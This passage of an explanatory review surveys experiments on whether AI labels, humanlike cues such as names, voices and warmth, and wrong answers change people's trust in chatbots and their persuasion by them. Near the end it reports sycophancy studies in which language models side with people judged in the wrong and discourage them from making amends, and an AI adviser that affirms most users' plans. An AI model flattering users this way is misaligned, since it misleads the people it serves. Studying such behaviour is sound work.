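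The negative machine heuristic includes the belief that machines are bad at reading emotions, but it may not have applied here because averaging twelve faces in half a second can feel more like measurement than empathy. The descriptions also favoured the AI. Participants read that it was an algorithm "trained to perform the task", while the human was another participant who had presumably found the faces as hard to judge as they had.

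The message contained only a judgment, "more sad" or "more happy". A participant who disagreed could consider only her own impression, her experience on earlier trials and the label. Someone in a debate about vaccines can also consider several hundred words of evidence, so it makes sense that the label matters more when the adviser gives only an answer. A reader who asks Clara for a yes or no about two tablets may be more like the people judging faces than the people debating conspiracies.

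### Real human advisers

All these chat experiments used machine replies under both labels, so they can't show how a chatbot compares with a person who writes their own replies. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, which had 572 participants after exclusions. Those making a decision entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

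Maier and colleagues did not deceive participants about their advisers, and told them so. Everyone with an AI adviser believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed it was a human. If so many people doubt a real human despite the researchers' assurance, it shouldn't be surprising that people doubt an AI presented as human.

People rated the AI much higher than the human advisers for rationality (5.82 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.98) and trustworthiness (5.64 against 4.35, d = 0.92). They also found its advice more convincing. But average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the AI (£25.80), people who talked to a human (£28.30) and people who got no advice (£30.40). These estimates aren't very precise. Judging from the reported statistics, AI advice could have led people to give anywhere from about £8 less to about £3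 more than human advice did.

These ratings don't isolate the effect of the label, because the two kinds of adviser behaved differently. The AI wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and was far more likely to share facts about the charity and give reasons for its recommendation. A participant who asked a stranger for help and got two short sentences back had reason to prefer the AI, whatever they believed about machines.

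The advisers agreed on the main point. When they suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. People will do the same thing if both advisers recommend it, even if they trust one more, so the extra trust had little opportunity to affect donations. The experiment shows that a large gap in rated trust need not appear in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the trust would be harmless if the AI had recommended something else.

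The AI's suggestions also cast doubt on the belief of Tomaino's participants that chatbots have fixed opinions. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it adapted to what people already wanted, and 87% of the AI advisers affirmed the participant's plan, compared with 47% of the humans. People who discover how readily the model adapts might argue with it more, and the advantage Tomaino describes could then fade.

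An AI that is meant to raise money can change donations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Maier and colleagues instructed their AI only to advise and to stay on the subject, so raising money was not its aim.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why AI persuades better than champion debaters and other skilled people. Human experts who had practised against the AI could match it once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can supply in a short time. The result supports the message-content account, although people may also take a large number of facts as a sign of expertise without checking any of them.

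### Why the results differ

The five experiments that changed the label disagree about whether it helps the AI, the human or neither.

| Experiment | Subject | The supposed human | Which label had more influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracies and other unfounded beliefs | An "expert" | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracies | A student, a journalist or a social worker in training | Human |
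| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI |
| Chen and colleagues | College fees for undocumented immigrants | A partner who claimed to be human | No significant difference |
| Glickman and Sharot | Whether faces look sad | Another participant | AI |

The effect of the AI label seems to depend on the type of human it is compared with. The AI label did better in the two experiments where the alternative was another participant, who had no special knowledge and was there only for the fee. When the alternative had a profession or some expertise, the AI label made no difference or did worse. Experiments with fixed texts show a similar pattern, with AI doing well against strangers and less well against scientists. However, in these experiments ordinary participants were used only for low-stakes questions, so the type of human and the subject varied together.

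Ballot and colleagues' humans may have had a further advantage. A student or a trainee who is practising difficult conversations has no obvious side in an argument about vaccines. As the researchers point out, the gap in perceived neutrality might reflect how neutral these particular people seemed and not how biased the AI seemed. A representative of a vaccine manufacturer would probably have done much worse under the same human label. (Experiments that directly change how biased a chatbot seems come later.)

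Ballot and colleagues prefer to explain the difference from Boissin's result by personal stakes. They argue that people are warier of AI in medicine, and that someone discussing her own health may use information about the source to judge more accurately. This is possible, but before they saw the results they had used the personal nature of health to predict the opposite. They expected the AI to do better because people would resist being corrected by a human on a sensitive subject. Standard theories of persuasion also predict that people pay less attention to the source when a question matters to them personally. An experiment could test the idea by randomly assigning people to a health question or a trivial one, under both labels.

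Another suggested explanation is timing. Ballot and colleagues think disappointing experiences and bad publicity may have made people more cautious about language models since Boissin's team collected their data. Consistent with this, Ballot and colleagues' AI-labelled chatbot reduced belief by less than Costello and colleagues' chatbot did among believers in COVID-19 conspiracies (7.9 points against 11.8, each compared with a control group). But the two confidence intervals overlap, and Ballot and colleagues deliberately recruited people who disliked the vaccine. Maier and colleagues' participants also did not seem to have turned against AI by 2026, although they rated it against weak competition.

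In their main analysis, Boissin and colleagues kept people who doubted they were chatting with an expert, whereas Ballot and colleagues removed people who doubted they were chatting with a human. That removal alone could explain most of the human's advantage, without a theory about attitudes to AI. The evidence that labelling a chatbot as human makes it more persuasive in conversation is therefore weaker than the 5.88-point advantage suggests. Ballot and colleagues could learn more from the answers of the 87 people they removed than from comparing their ages again.

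The results suggest that a notice is weak protection against persuasion. Costello's participants changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI, as did the people who talked to Chen and colleagues' self-declared AI. Even if Ballot's full 5.88-point difference is real, people who knew still changed their minds more than half as much as those who didn't. If a company identified Clara as software, she would lose little of her influence, and she might even gain some on questions her readers don't care enough to argue about.

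## Experiments that make a chatbot more or less humanlike

Clara keeps her name and friendly greeting even when a notice says she is software. Researchers can instead vary those cues while truthfully telling everyone that the source is an AI. They randomly assign people to a version with many humanlike cues or one with few. In the painkiller case, every reader would see "AI health assistant" at the top of the screen, but half would get the advice from Clara and half would get the same advice from the grey panel.

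Making a chatbot more or less humanlike tests the social account more directly than changing its label does, because both groups know they are dealing with a machine. Researchers still have to measure both how human the chatbot seems and how much people trust it, because either can change without the other.

Older work on machines gave researchers reason to expect that people would trust a chatbot more if it seemed more human. In 2014, Waytz and colleagues had people use a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car with a female voice and the name Iris. People trusted Iris most. Michelle Cohn and colleagues cited this result in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) when they predicted that humanlike cues might also raise trust in language models. But Iris had both a name and a voice, so the experiment couldn't show which mattered. A car that steers itself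 also gives people evidence of its competence, which a chatbot's name does not.

### Name, icon, reply speed and sociable tone

The largest experiment on chatbots started by asking users what seems human to them. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. When they described what had or hadn't felt human, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% mentioned how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness. Yet 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked them about it, so the question itself may have put the idea in their heads. (The percentages for the open answers are rough. A language model sorted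 them, and the people who checked its work often disagreed with each other.)

A second experiment used these features with 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. It varied two sets of cues, design and sociability. The humanlike design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length, while the machinelike design had a robot emoji and gave quick, uniform, neutral replies. The more sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable version stuck mainly to facts and the task.

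People who got both sets of humanlike cues rated the chatbot 0.386 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than people who got neither (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). The design cues alone raised the rating by 0.204 points and the sociable cues alone by 0.181. These add up almost exactly to the combined effect, so neither set seems to have strengthened the other's effect.

Users also sent more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25). This may be weak evidence of how they felt, since a chatbot that asks friendly questions gives them something to answer. The chatbot also wrote more, and longer replies from each side may have encouraged longer replies from the other.

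Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change. Neither did trust, on average, whether the researchers asked about it or measured it with money.

### The trust game

To measure trust with money, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used the trust game, a standard economics exercise. A participant starts with 100 points, which she can later exchange for cash, and decides how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers triple whatever she sends, and the chatbot decides how much to give back. If she sends 50, the chatbot receives 150. She finishes with 125 points if it returns half of the 150, and 50 if it returns nothing. The amount she sends measures how willing she is to rely on the chatbot when she could lose money.

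People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002).

A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that a cue has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Researchers can tell these apart with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out, in either direction, the smallest effect that would matter. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues set that effect at d = 0.20, meaning that a randomly chosen person with the humanlike chatbot would send more than a randomly chosen person with the machinelike one about 56% of the time, instead of 50%. The data ruled out an effect that large for every comparison. With about 600 people in each group, any effect larger than about d = 0.1 is unlikely.

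The result is convincing for this game, but the game was a hard test for humanlike design. The researchers told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Such an AI has no reason to return anything in a one-round game, whatever its name. A friendly manner would have had to outweigh what participants had been explicitly told about the AI's motive.

Like giving a card number to Sundar and Kim's chat agent, entrusting money is different from believing a claim. The researchers also asked people whether they trusted the chatbot's information to be correct, which is closer to measuring belief, but a four-minute chat about favourite foods contains few claims that anyone would doubt.

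### Brazil and Japan

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found some signs that an average effect of zero hid opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people write more, want to use the chatbot again, see it more as a friend and say that they trusted it more. In Japan, people who got the humanlike name, emoji and informal replies without the extra warmth said they trusted the chatbot less, and they were less inclined to use it again or see it as a friend.

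The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and the results warrant caution. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.40 or more. The researchers also compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 estimates. Even if humanlike design had no effect, about five of these would be statistically significant by chance. The researchers wrote an analysis plan beforehand but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. The differences in trust that they highlight are in what people said, not in how many points they sent.

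Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are used to humanlike machines may notice more quickly when one seems inauthentic. The Japanese result, if it is real, therefore need not mean that people there dislike such machines. Slang, emojis and uneven delays may also just seem like poor service, and these design cues did not clearly make the chatbot seem more human to Japanese participants.

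In the first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot 3.98 out of 5 for humanlikeness on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of that gap may arise because people in some countries choose the ends of a rating scale more readily. The second study avoids this problem by comparing two versions within one country, so it is better evidence of what a designer can change.

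### A pause before the answer

Schimmelpfennig's experiment changed reply speed along with other features, so it can't show what a delay does by itself. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people found a language model's replies more thoughtful after waiting 9 to 20 seconds than after waiting 2, but their trust varied little.

Delays had a worse effect in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), where people spoke aloud with characters in virtual reality. Longer delays made the characters seem less competent and made people less willing to talk to them again. A pause in a text chat can look like thinking, while silence in a spoken conversation is awkward and may suggest a fault. The effect of replying at human speed therefore depends on the setting, and a designer who slows Clara's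 text replies to make her seem considerate might have to make her reply faster on the telephone.

### A voice and the word "I"

The experiment in *Believing Anthropomorphism* was closer to the painkiller case. Its 2,165 American participants clicked to ask 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. One was whether to take the medicine Topamax when already taking Tylenol (paracetamol). Everyone got the same answers, except that the opening was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

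The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by about 0.7 points on a scale that runs to 25, and made the answers seem more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they would check the answer elsewhere. The voice increased perceived accuracy more for answers about health than for answers about medication or careers.

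Saying "I" had no effect on how human the system seemed. When the system said "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, but its answers about careers as less accurate and more risky. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" may sound like an expert when the subject is medication and like somebody's opinion when it is careers. It would be easy to invent an equally good explanation for the opposite results. People may also have stopped noticing a phrase that opened all 20 answers.

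The voice is the more interesting cue because it changed how people judged the message, perhaps by making the system seem more competent. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed part of the same data and found that people who heard the voice also rated the system as slightly more competent, although the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for education, race and gender. In Schimmelpfennig's study, name, icon and sociable tone changed neither perceived competence nor trust. Another possible explanation, unrelated to seeing the machine as a person, is that hearing the words while reading them makes an answer easier to take in.

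The effect was small. In the re-analysis, someone with an even chance of calling a written answer at least "mostly accurate" would have about a 55% chance of doing so with the voice. As far as the researchers knew, all the answers were true, so the voice moved people's ratings closer to the facts. It is unclear whether the voice would also make false answers seem more accurate, which would be more worrying.

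### Four generations

The re-analysis covered 1,485 of the original participants, in four generations of similar size, and found that the cues did not work differently on people of different ages. The voice raised perceived humanlikeness and accuracy by about the same amount in every generation, and "I" again made no general difference. The re-analysis isn't an independent replication, since these people had already contributed to the first result.

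The generations judged the system differently, whichever version they got. Generation Z (aged 18 to 26) found it the least human and the least trustworthy, and rated its answers as less accurate. Baby boomers (aged 58 to 77) found it more human than average but its answers less accurate than average. If finding a system human were enough to make people believe it, boomers should have rated its answers as more accurate than average.

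Older people said they were more likely to check answers about health and medication, which seems sensible because they take more medicines, and less likely to check answers about cooking or travel. A single survey can't show whether such differences come from age or from the technology each generation grew up with, or how long they will last. Schimmelpfennig's first study found a different age pattern, with perceived humanlikeness rising until roughly the late forties and then falling.

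### Warmth, competence and empathy

Few of these studies deliberately changed how competent the chatbot was. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied both warmth and competence by instructing Gemini 2.0 to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each, which gave nine combinations. A second group of participants talked with versions that combined two kinds of empathy in nine ways instead. Each of the 115 participants had 18 exchanges with the model on one assigned topic and rated it on seven-point scales after every second exchange.

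Going from minimal to maximal had these effects:

| What the researchers increased | Humanlikeness | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) | +0.49 | No significant change |
| Cognitive empathy (working out what the user thinks and feels) | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Warmth mainly made the model seem human. It also raised trust, but only about a quarter as much as competence, whose main effect was on trust. People who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle with the model found it more human than people who discussed biology or history, but trusted it no more.

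The result for cognitive empathy is hard to interpret because the instruction to show more of it raised ratings of the model's cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, but ratings of its competence by 0.80. People may have trusted this version more because it seemed more competent, rather than because it seemed to understand them.

In this experiment, a model instructed to be less capable and less coherent presumably gave worse answers, and people who trust worse answers less are responding to the content as well as to any cue of competence. The large effect of competence therefore supports the message-content account at least as well as it supports either of the others. Most of the effect (1.97 of the 2.31 points) came from the step between minimal and medium competence, which suggests that low competence reduced trust more than high competence increased it.

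These effects are much larger than Schimmelpfennig's, partly because each person used all nine versions and could compare a warm chatbot with a cold one. People who use only one version can't make that comparison. The participants were also mostly students, with an average age of 21.

### Two routes through trust

If warmth makes a chatbot seem human and competence makes people trust it, a humanlike adviser might affect cognitive and affective trust differently. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested this with 1,256 people who asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers varied the chatbot's picture (a photograph of a man or a computer), name ("David" or a bot code) and writing style (friendly and chatty or formal and procedural), in all eight combinations.

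The human style of writing raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised it by 0.20, a borderline result, and the name David by 0.01. None of the cues, alone or combined, significantly changed either kind of trust.

However, people who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more. Each extra point of perceived humanlikeness was associated with 0.40 points more affective trust and 0.22 points more cognitive trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems.

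If the whole correlation is causal, the reported figures imply that the friendly style would raise affective trust by about 0.12 points (0.29 × 0.40) and cognitive trust by about 0.06 points (0.29 × 0.22). The experiment was too small to detect such effects reliably, so finding none doesn't rule out an indirect effect. But effects this small would be of almost no use to a designer who wanted more trust. As in the surveys, a general liking for the adviser could also explain the correlation.

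Reani and colleagues warn that humanlike advisers may make people feel safer than they should, but their results support this only in part. People who saw the adviser as one point more human rated its recommended investment 0.08 points riskier overall. This figure combines 0.07 points lower perceived risk through cognitive trust with 0.15 points higher perceived risk apart from it. The results fit the warning somewhat better for people who said they knew little about investing. Among them, the link through cognitive trust was a little stronger, and the opposite association was indistinguishable from zero. Affective trust did not lower perceived risk, so people could like the adviser without feeling safer with its advice.

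### Warmth in an argument

These ratings don't show whether a warmer chatbot changes anyone's mind. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) examined this using a fictional dispute, so that nobody could have an opinion on it beforehand. In the story, the city of Harborview plans a flood barrier, and experts recommend setting aside a budget for its risks. The 407 British participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

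The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. In the warm version, it also praised people's questions and added emojis. In the tailored version, it related its points to each participant's job, studies or hobbies, so a gardener might have read about flood barriers in terms of drainage.

The plain assistant, neither warm nor tailored, lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, while adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. Decisions hardly depended on the version. With each one, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so some might have switched anyway, but only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it.

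This result doesn't fit well with the idea that a friendly manner makes people easier to persuade. Nor does Boissin's experiment on conspiracy theories, where a chatty tone made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have made people suspect an attempt to persuade them, but then the two together should have raised even more suspicion. They also suggest that personal references suit a warm assistant and clash with a neutral one. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with a similar pattern, in which people trusted warm chatbots more than competent ones if the chatbots were humanlike, and less if they were machinelike. Perhaps cues work best when they match, though nobody predicted the flood-barrier result.

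Participants with more trust in the assistant's competence moved further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust in it moved less. The researchers measured trust after the decision, so these patterns don't show what caused what. They are consistent with Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it were not.

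### Which cues changed which outcomes

| Cue | Seemed more human? | Trust and perceived accuracy | Behaviour or belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name, icon, uneven replies and sociable tone together (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | Yes | No overall change | More messages, but no more money entrusted |
| Synthetic voice (*Believing Anthropomorphism*) | Yes | Answers seemed more accurate, but the system no more trustworthy | No data |
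| "I" (*Believing Anthropomorphism*) | No | Up for medication, down for careers | No data |
| Human name alone (Reani and colleagues) | No | No change | No data |
| Friendly writing style (Reani and colleagues) | Yes | No significant change | No data |
| Warmth (Kadambi and colleagues) | Yes | Trust rose a little | No data |
| Warmth (Yazan and colleagues) | No data, but it seemed warmer | No change in trust | Less persuasive alone, with no detectable change in decisions |

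Designers can fairly easily make a chatbot seem more human, but this seldom makes people trust it much more. The clearest gains came from the chatbot's voice, which changed how accurate people thought it was, and from its competence, which changed how much they trusted it.

The other cues may have done so little because the plain versions already seemed quite human. In Schimmelpfennig's first study, 68% of people called the ordinary chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike, and Yazan's participants rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth. Even without a name or emojis, a model that answers in fluent sentences and follows what someone says has most of the features people mention when they explain what makes a chatbot feel human. The experiments therefore show that adding more humanlike cues has little effect. They don't show that people would believe a chatbot just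 as readily if it answered like a database.

Most of the experiments also used text, although the one cue that changed perceived accuracy was a voice, and the people who heard it clicked through prepared questions instead of having a conversation. Participants also had little to lose, since those who asked about medicines weren't deciding what to take and those who asked David about investments weren't putting in their own savings. Someone who is ill and frightened, and wants comfort as well as an answer, might respond to Clara's warmth more than these participants did.

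Nearly all the experiments lasted a single session, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran one for four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. They made the versions by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity, which let them adjust its sociability by degrees.

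In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Over the month, those who used them reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points) and slightly more reliance on the AI (2.7 points). The reliance score covered acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Moderately sociable versions had the strongest effects, and the most intense ones put some people off.

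The extra reliance is small and self-reported, and part of it is wanting to talk to the AI rather than believing what it says. But perceived helpfulness didn't rise as reliance grew, as one would expect it to if people relied on the AI because its answers had proved useful. An experiment that ended after the first conversation would have measured mostly the effect of novelty.

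## Experiments in which the chatbot gives wrong answers

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, a voice made answers seem more accurate, but the answers were true, so the voice did no harm. To distinguish useful trust from overreliance (accepting wrong answers), researchers must include some answers they know are false.

Ideally, these experiments also include true answers. Suppose a warm tone raises acceptance of false answers from 40% to 50%. If acceptance of true answers also rises, from 70% to 80%, the tone has made people more trusting in general. If it stays at 70%, they have become worse at telling true answers from false ones. People believe more falsehoods in both cases, but in the first they also believe more truths, and if the chatbot is usually right, the added true beliefs could outnumber the added false ones.

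People can also use a chatbot's false answers without trusting it. In the laboratory study *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 participants answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Researchers planted plausible misinformation in the chatbot's answers and measured how much of it appeared in the work participants submitted. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the people who relied on the chatbot too much often copied whole paragraphs without first reading the task properly. Someone who pastes a paragraph unread hasn't judged its source, so neither the machine account nor the social account explains much of this copying.

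### A health assistant that was always wrong

Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got back misinformation, in a style that was either more or less conversational. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the misinformation more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

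Liao and Sundar explain this through the negative machine heuristic. Participants knew the assistant was an AI, so they may have expected something mechanical that couldn't judge or sense how they felt. A stiff reply fits that expectation, but a conversational one seems to come from something that has understood the question, which weakens the expectation and raises trust. On this explanation, a humanlike style can raise trust by removing a doubt about machines, even if it doesn't make anyone feel cared for.

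It isn't clear why that doubt should matter here, since a machine could be bad at detecting emotion and still give correct information about cancer treatments. Sundar told McVerry that a conversational answer seems tailored because it is so specific to the question. Perhaps people worry that an automated system has misunderstood them or given a stock reply, and a conversational answer removes that worry without giving them any evidence about ginger.

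If the style works by removing a doubt, that could explain why humanlike cues raised trust so little in chatbots that already wrote fluently. The style should then also work best on people who start with a low opinion of machines, which researchers could test by asking about that opinion first.

The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random, but they couldn't assign people's beliefs about machines. Someone who found the answer convincing for another reason might also have described the assistant as less mechanical. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar linked the extra trust to the social presence heuristic, the sense of dealing with a social being. Both explanations could be right, since a chatbot that seems like a social being probably also seems less mechanical. But social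 presence is part of the social account, while the negative heuristic is part of the machine account, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

### Clicking a button to check

Liao and Sundar also varied the help people got in judging the answer. One group had no way to check it. Another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click such a button before continuing.

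The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. When clicking was optional, nearly half did. Those people may already have doubted the assistant, so their lower trust doesn't by itself show that checking caused it. The required check avoids this problem because people who trusted the assistant had to click too.

The result fits Sundar's distinction between cues and actions. The icon gives people a general warning that they have probably seen many times, while clicking the button gives them information about the particular answer. But every answer in the experiment was false, so an honest check could only give people reason to distrust the assistant. Liao and Sundar can't tell whether the people who checked became better at judging its answers or would also have doubted a true one.

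Checking also weakened the positive machine heuristic, according to the conference abstract. This is a favourable belief about machines, whereas the belief that conversational style weakened was unfavourable. If conversational style does not affect the favourable belief, contrary to what Sundar expected of humanlike design in 2008, then at least until someone checks, a chatbot like Clara can seem as accurate as a machine but less obtuse.

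### Warm answers and web searches

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered three correctly and three wrongly. Some participants got neutrally worded answers, while others got the same answers with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer to explore the topic further at the end. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

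The table shows the estimated effect of warmth, which the researchers report in log-odds. The third column shows what that effect means for someone who would have had an even chance with the neutral chatbot.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | A 50% chance becomes | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 67% | .030 |
| Agreeing with a correct answer | 0.66 | 66% | .057 |
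| Agreeing with any answer | 0.47 | 62% | .077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 43% | .347 |

Yazan and colleagues estimate that warmth had almost the same effect on agreement whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They conclude that warmth matters specifically when the chatbot is wrong, because only that estimate is statistically significant, but having one p-value below .05 and the other above it is not evidence that the effects differ. If warmth had any effect, it probably made people more likely to agree in general, and it doesn't seem to have made them worse at spotting errors.

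Even the general effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for wrong answers runs from almost no effect (50% becoming 52%) to a very large one (50% becoming 80%). The researchers also adjusted for how much people trusted chatbots, which they measured at the end. If warmth raised trust and trust raised agreement, that adjustment would hide part of warmth's effect.

One of the chatbot's wrong answers wasn't clearly wrong. Participants were asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer key listed 2009, when France did so, but the chatbot answered 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that Estonia would be correct on a slightly different reading of the question. Participants did worst on this question, and some of their apparent overreliance on the chatbot may reflect a reasonable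 interpretation of the wording.

### Who checks, and what they find

According to records of web use, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none, so nearly three quarters did the same thing every time. Participants were no more likely to look something up when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Warmth made no significant difference to checking.

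This is evidence against the idea that people can protect themselves by checking answers that look doubtful. A false answer about plant biodiversity doesn't look doubtful to someone who knows nothing about the subject. Many participants commented that they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but the browser records suggest that whether they checked depended far more on habit.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult the web. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an existing attitude that explains the lack of checking. But they measured trust after the quiz, so the causation could also run the other way. People who checked may have reported less trust because they discovered that the chatbot was often wrong.

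Checking the web didn't make people more accurate either. This is less surprising given that the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot told people that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Dolphins had done so five years earlier, but the elephant study became more famous, so a quick search could easily confirm the mistake. Real chatbots often go wrong for the same reason, which makes this a fair test of a difficult case. It doesn't show that web searches are useless against errors that a chatbot has invented.

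People who consulted other AI tools answered more accurately, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so. Their follow-up analysis weakens this advice, because the same person was no more accurate on questions where she consulted other AI tools more than she usually did (an estimate of 0.00). As with Klein and Utz's panel, the advantage came entirely from differences between people, so people who use several AI tools may just be better at this sort of quiz.

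Agreement with the chatbot was more strongly linked to beliefs about what machines can do than to warmth. After each question, participants rated how difficult it was for the chatbot. For someone with a 50% chance of agreeing, rating the question one standard deviation harder was associated with a drop to 14%. This scepticism helped participants when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right. The machine-heuristic account predicts this pattern, but participants may also have rated a question as difficult for the chatbot because they had just rejected its answer.

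### Advice that flatters

Unlike quiz questions, much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a model's output can be partly correct or subjective, and that people may take it as definitive when it agrees with what they already believe. The problem is worse if the model tends to agree with people whatever they believe.

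Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

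Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with about 800 people each. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them. The table shows the differences, on seven-point scales, between people who got approval and those who got criticism.

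| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a human or AI label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither tone nor label significantly changed how much the flattery affected these judgments. People trusted the reply more when they thought a human had written it, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for moral qualities such as integrity, but they were no more swayed by it. The reply's assessment of their behaviour mattered far more than its apparent author or tone, as the message-content account predicts. However, the experiments were too small to rule out every effect of style. Judging from the reported confidence intervals, a warm tone could have strengthened or weakened the flattery's effect by half a point without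 the researchers detecting it.

Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people mentioned objectivity about equally often when the chatbot criticised them, so flattery doesn't seem to be the reason. Participants apparently saw both chatbots as impartial, although each had taken a side. The positive machine heuristic would explain this, but so would the fact that both chatbots gave reasons.

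In the experiment with labels, flattery had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This makes sense, since praise means more when it seems impartial. But participants rated the adviser's objectivity afterwards, as they did neutrality in Ballot's experiment, so the flattery itself may have made the adviser seem more objective.

The gaps in the table are between approval and disapproval, so they don't show how much flattery alone moved anyone. Part of the two-point difference in the first experiment may come from people who felt chastened. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutrality as approval. Another difficulty is that the researchers decided in advance whose side the chatbot would take in the live chats, so some of the people it approved of had presumably behaved well.

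### When warmth makes the answers worse

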